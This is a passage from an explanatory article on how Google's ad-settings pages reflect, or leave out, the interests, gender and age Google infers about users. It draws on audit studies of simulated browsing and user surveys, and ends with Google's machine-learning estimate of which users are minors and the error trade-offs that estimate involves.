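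In May 2014 Datta and colleagues used this method to test the page's gender setting. They set it to "female" for 500 simulated users and "male" for another 500, then sent all of them to 100 websites about employment. The classifier correctly predicted the gender of 93 percent of the 100 test users. The two ads that best identified the male group were for a career coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

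So the gender setting did affect the ads, at least for people who seemed to be looking for work. But the result depended heavily on one advertiser. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all to simulated men, which was too few for a significant result. They also found no significant difference between simulated men and women who had not visited the employment sites, though they could have missed a small effect.

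Datta and colleagues could not determine who was responsible for the difference, because they saw only the settings and the ads. The advertiser may have asked Google to favour men, or software at either company may have learned that men were more likely to click.

The researchers had also chosen the gender themselves. Their result shows that Google used a gender entered on the page, but Google may have given less weight to one it had guessed from browsing.

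Editing interests could also change the ads. The researchers had simulated users visit two dating sites, then removed the dating interest from the settings of half the users. That group saw 34 ads containing words related to dating, compared with 109 in the other group. A similar experiment with weight loss found no significant change.

### Rehab ads and an empty list of interests

To test whether the page was complete, Datta and colleagues looked for what they call opacity, which occurs when some browsing activity significantly changes the ads a person sees but has no effect on the page. They chose this extreme case because partial omissions are hard to identify. An ad may match an interest that is missing from the page, but Google may have chosen it because of a related interest that the page lists. Finding no opacity would not prove that the page was complete.

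The researchers sent 500 simulated users to 100 popular websites about substance abuse, while another 500 did nothing. Afterwards the page listed no interests for either group. But the users who had visited the sites saw 3,309 ads for Watershed Rehab, a drug and alcohol treatment centre, which made up 16 percent of all their ads. The control group never saw these ads, or any others containing the word "rehab". Variations on the experiment, including one that collected ads from *The Guardian*, gave similar results.

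The likely explanation is remarketing, which means showing people ads for sites they have already visited. Watershed's website was among the 100 that the simulated users visited. If so, Google needed only a record that the browser had been to Watershed's site, and did not need to infer that anyone had a drug problem.

Such a record still reveals something sensitive, especially if other people use the same computer and see the ads. Google's rules prohibited advertisers from remarketing based on health information, and Datta and colleagues considered the rehab ads a violation. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Google later added a statement to the page saying that the page did not cover remarketing.

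The researchers also tested disabilities, infertility, mental disorders and adult websites. Only disabilities produced a significant change in the ads. Simulated users who had visited disability sites saw ads for mobility lifters and standing wheelchairs 1,076 times, while the control group never did. Google did add interests to their settings pages, but none directly related to disability. Remarketing is again the likely explanation, because the simulated users had visited the advertiser's site.

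These experiments show that Google left out information about interests and past visits, but not that it hid anyone's age or gender. Testing for a hidden gender would be harder. If a browser visited sites read mostly by women, its ads might change because of the sites' topics, whatever gender Google had assigned to it.

### Did Google leave out sensitive interests?

In their 2022 data, Reitinger and colleagues found signs that Google was keeping sensitive interests off the page. They used a browser extension to infer participants' interests from the web pages they visited, then compared the results with Google's lists. Across all participants, 12 percent of the interests the extension inferred were sensitive, compared with 3 percent of those Google displayed. For the average participant, the figures were 9 percent and 3 percent.

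The difference is smaller in absolute numbers because Google's lists were about twice as long. Google displayed an average of 216 interests per person, of which about six (3 percent) were sensitive. The extension inferred 110, of which about ten (9 percent) were sensitive. But Google could also draw on searches, videos and older activity, while the extension had only a week of browsing, so one might have expected Google to list more sensitive interests.

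A lack of data probably does not explain the gap, because Google had trackers on sites in every sensitive category the researchers found. They suggest that Google may have avoided putting people in sensitive categories, or may have put them there and hidden the result. The page would look the same either way, but the implications for privacy are very different. Errors by the extension could also explain part of the gap, since it chose the right category only about 71 percent of the time.

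The repeated copies also show that, for the median participant, the number of entries changed 28 times in a week. Google did not indicate on the page that entries had changed or explain when and why it had added them.

### Blank pages for logged-out users

Tschantz and colleagues suggest that logged-out participants' pages had many blanks because people's browsing may be less visible to Google, or harder for it to interpret, than some fear. But they could not see what Google used to choose ads, so Google may instead have inferred more than it displayed. Their data support the statement in the abstract that Google often "does not show an inference", but not the statement in the introduction that it often "makes no inference".

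There is some evidence for each explanation. Google also labelled many people "unknown" in its reports to advertisers, from whom it had little reason to hide a usable label. This suggests that many of the blanks were genuine. But the simulated users in the rehab experiment, who had started without cookies and were presumably logged out, received targeted ads even though their pages listed no interests. A blank page therefore did not mean that Google had no useful information about a browser.

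Google later stopped showing these settings to logged-out users, so no one could repeat this part of the study. The change also removed the best available test of how well Google could infer age and gender from browsing alone.

### How people react to the labels

An incomplete page may also affect how people feel about profiling. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023) studied this with 170 Americans in May 2022. Participants installed a browser extension that showed them up to nine of their past activities on Google Search, YouTube and Google Maps. Some were from the past week and others were about 3 or 18 months old. For each activity, participants wrote the advertising interests they thought Google would learn from it.

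This exercise had little overall effect on how concerned people were about Google's data collection. Concern fell for 27 people, rose for 29 and stayed the same for 114. The researchers then showed participants the interests Google had actually assigned to them, except for the 37 who had turned personalised ads off. Among the remaining 133, concern fell for 46, rose for 12 and stayed the same for 75.

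Participants' own labels were often more specific than Google's, naming particular games, television services and music albums rather than broad categories. Only 700 of the 2,615 labels written by people with personalised ads turned on also appeared on their settings pages. Some of the missing labels, such as "depression" and "Christianity", were on subjects that Google treats as sensitive or bans as advertising categories.

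Farke and colleagues call the fall in concern a possible "generic paradox". Each label looks too general to worry about, but a long list can describe a person quite precisely. The median participant had 180 interests. However, only ten people said they were unconcerned because the labels were generic, while 12 said the labels posed little risk and 21 said they were inaccurate.

The study does not fully establish that seeing the labels caused the fall, because no comparison group answered the questions again without seeing the labels. The last question also seems to have asked about Google learning people's interests, while the earlier ones asked about the amount of information it collected. People may mind Google learning their interests less. If the labels reassured people, some of that reassurance was unjustified, because the page did not cover everything Google could use.

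### My Ad Center

My Ad Center is the successor to Ad Settings. According to Google's help page *Control what data Google uses to show you ads*, the account information it uses for ads includes gender, age range and language, which people change in their Google Account. My Ad Center also displays categories that Google infers from activity on its own sites and apps. For example, Google may put someone who searches for nappies in the category "Parents of toddlers". Users can correct a category or turn it off. If they turn off personalised ads altogether, Google deletes all their category information.

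People can also stop Google from using their search activity, YouTube history or general location to personalise ads, but Google may still save the data or use it for other purposes, such as recommending videos.

The help page does not mention estimated ages or genders, although Google tells advertisers that it sometimes estimates demographics from activity. It also does not describe a way for signed-out users to see what Google has inferred about them. A new study based on My Ad Center would therefore probably measure mostly whether people had given Google their correct age and gender.

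### Google's estimate of who is under 18

Google now estimates age to identify minors as well as to choose ads. In *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, Brooks (2025), a Google vice president, announced that the company would use machine learning to estimate whether American users were under 18, starting with a small group. Brooks wrote that Google already did this in some other countries. In September 2026 Google announced that it would gradually introduce this in Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google to begin using age assurance tech to identify underage accounts in Canada* (2026).

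The model uses information already associated with an account, such as the person's searches and the kinds of videos they have watched. In *How Google helps provide an age-appropriate experience*, Google says it may also consider how long someone has had the account and whether it includes a form of payment.

In *Understanding YouTube's Age Assurance Protections*, YouTube says it applies its age-estimation model regardless of the birth date in the account. The age that users see in their account may therefore differ from the one Google acts on. A 30-year-old who entered the right birth date could still lose access to adult content if the model misclassifies them as a teenager.

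Adults whom Google wrongly judges to be under 18 can no longer watch age-restricted videos on YouTube or use adult-only apps from Google Play. Google turns off Timeline, the location history in Maps, and turns on YouTube's reminders to take a break and go to bed. Those who upload videos have their new uploads set to private by default and cannot earn money from viewers' gifts on vertical livestreams.

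Google also stops personalising these users' ads and blocks ads in sensitive categories such as alcohol and gambling. The change also covers ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps when it uses account information to choose them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Use Machine Learning To Determine Age For Ads & More*.

Correcting this estimate takes more effort than correcting an age on the old Ad Settings page, where users could edit the entry. Adults have to prove their age, for example with a government ID, a selfie or, in some cases, a credit card. According to *Google Starts Using AI in Canada to Flag Under-18 Accounts* (Blake, 2026), Google's practice in Canada is to keep the date of birth from an ID and delete the image after a short period. For selfies, it uses a service called PrivateID, which returns a decision about the person's age without giving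 Google the photo.

Google notifies people by email and in its products when it thinks they may be under 18, and explains how their settings have changed. Brooks does not mention any notice for people Google classifies as adults, or any page that shows the model's confidence or the evidence for its estimate. A teenager whom Google mistakes for an adult may never learn that it estimated their age.

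On Ad Settings, Google could leave an age blank when it was unsure. With the new system, it applies the stricter settings whenever it is not confident that someone is old enough. This protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

Neither Brooks's announcement nor the help pages give any error rates. According to the article *YouTube's selfie collection, AI age checks are concerning, privacy experts say*, YouTube does not seem to have had outsiders audit the system. Android Authority found many complaints on Reddit from adults whom YouTube had flagged as minors. These complaints cannot show how common such errors are, and they are unlikely to reveal teenagers mistaken for adults, who have little reason to object.

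A single accuracy figure would not be enough to judge the system either. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy* explains that an age check makes two kinds of errors, accepting people who are too young and rejecting people who are old enough. For a given method, reducing one kind increases the other. The effect on users also depends on how many of them are minors.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 users are under 18, and a model flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults. It would classify nearly 95 percent of users correctly. But it would flag 90 minors and 95 adults, so more than half of the people facing restrictions would be adults.
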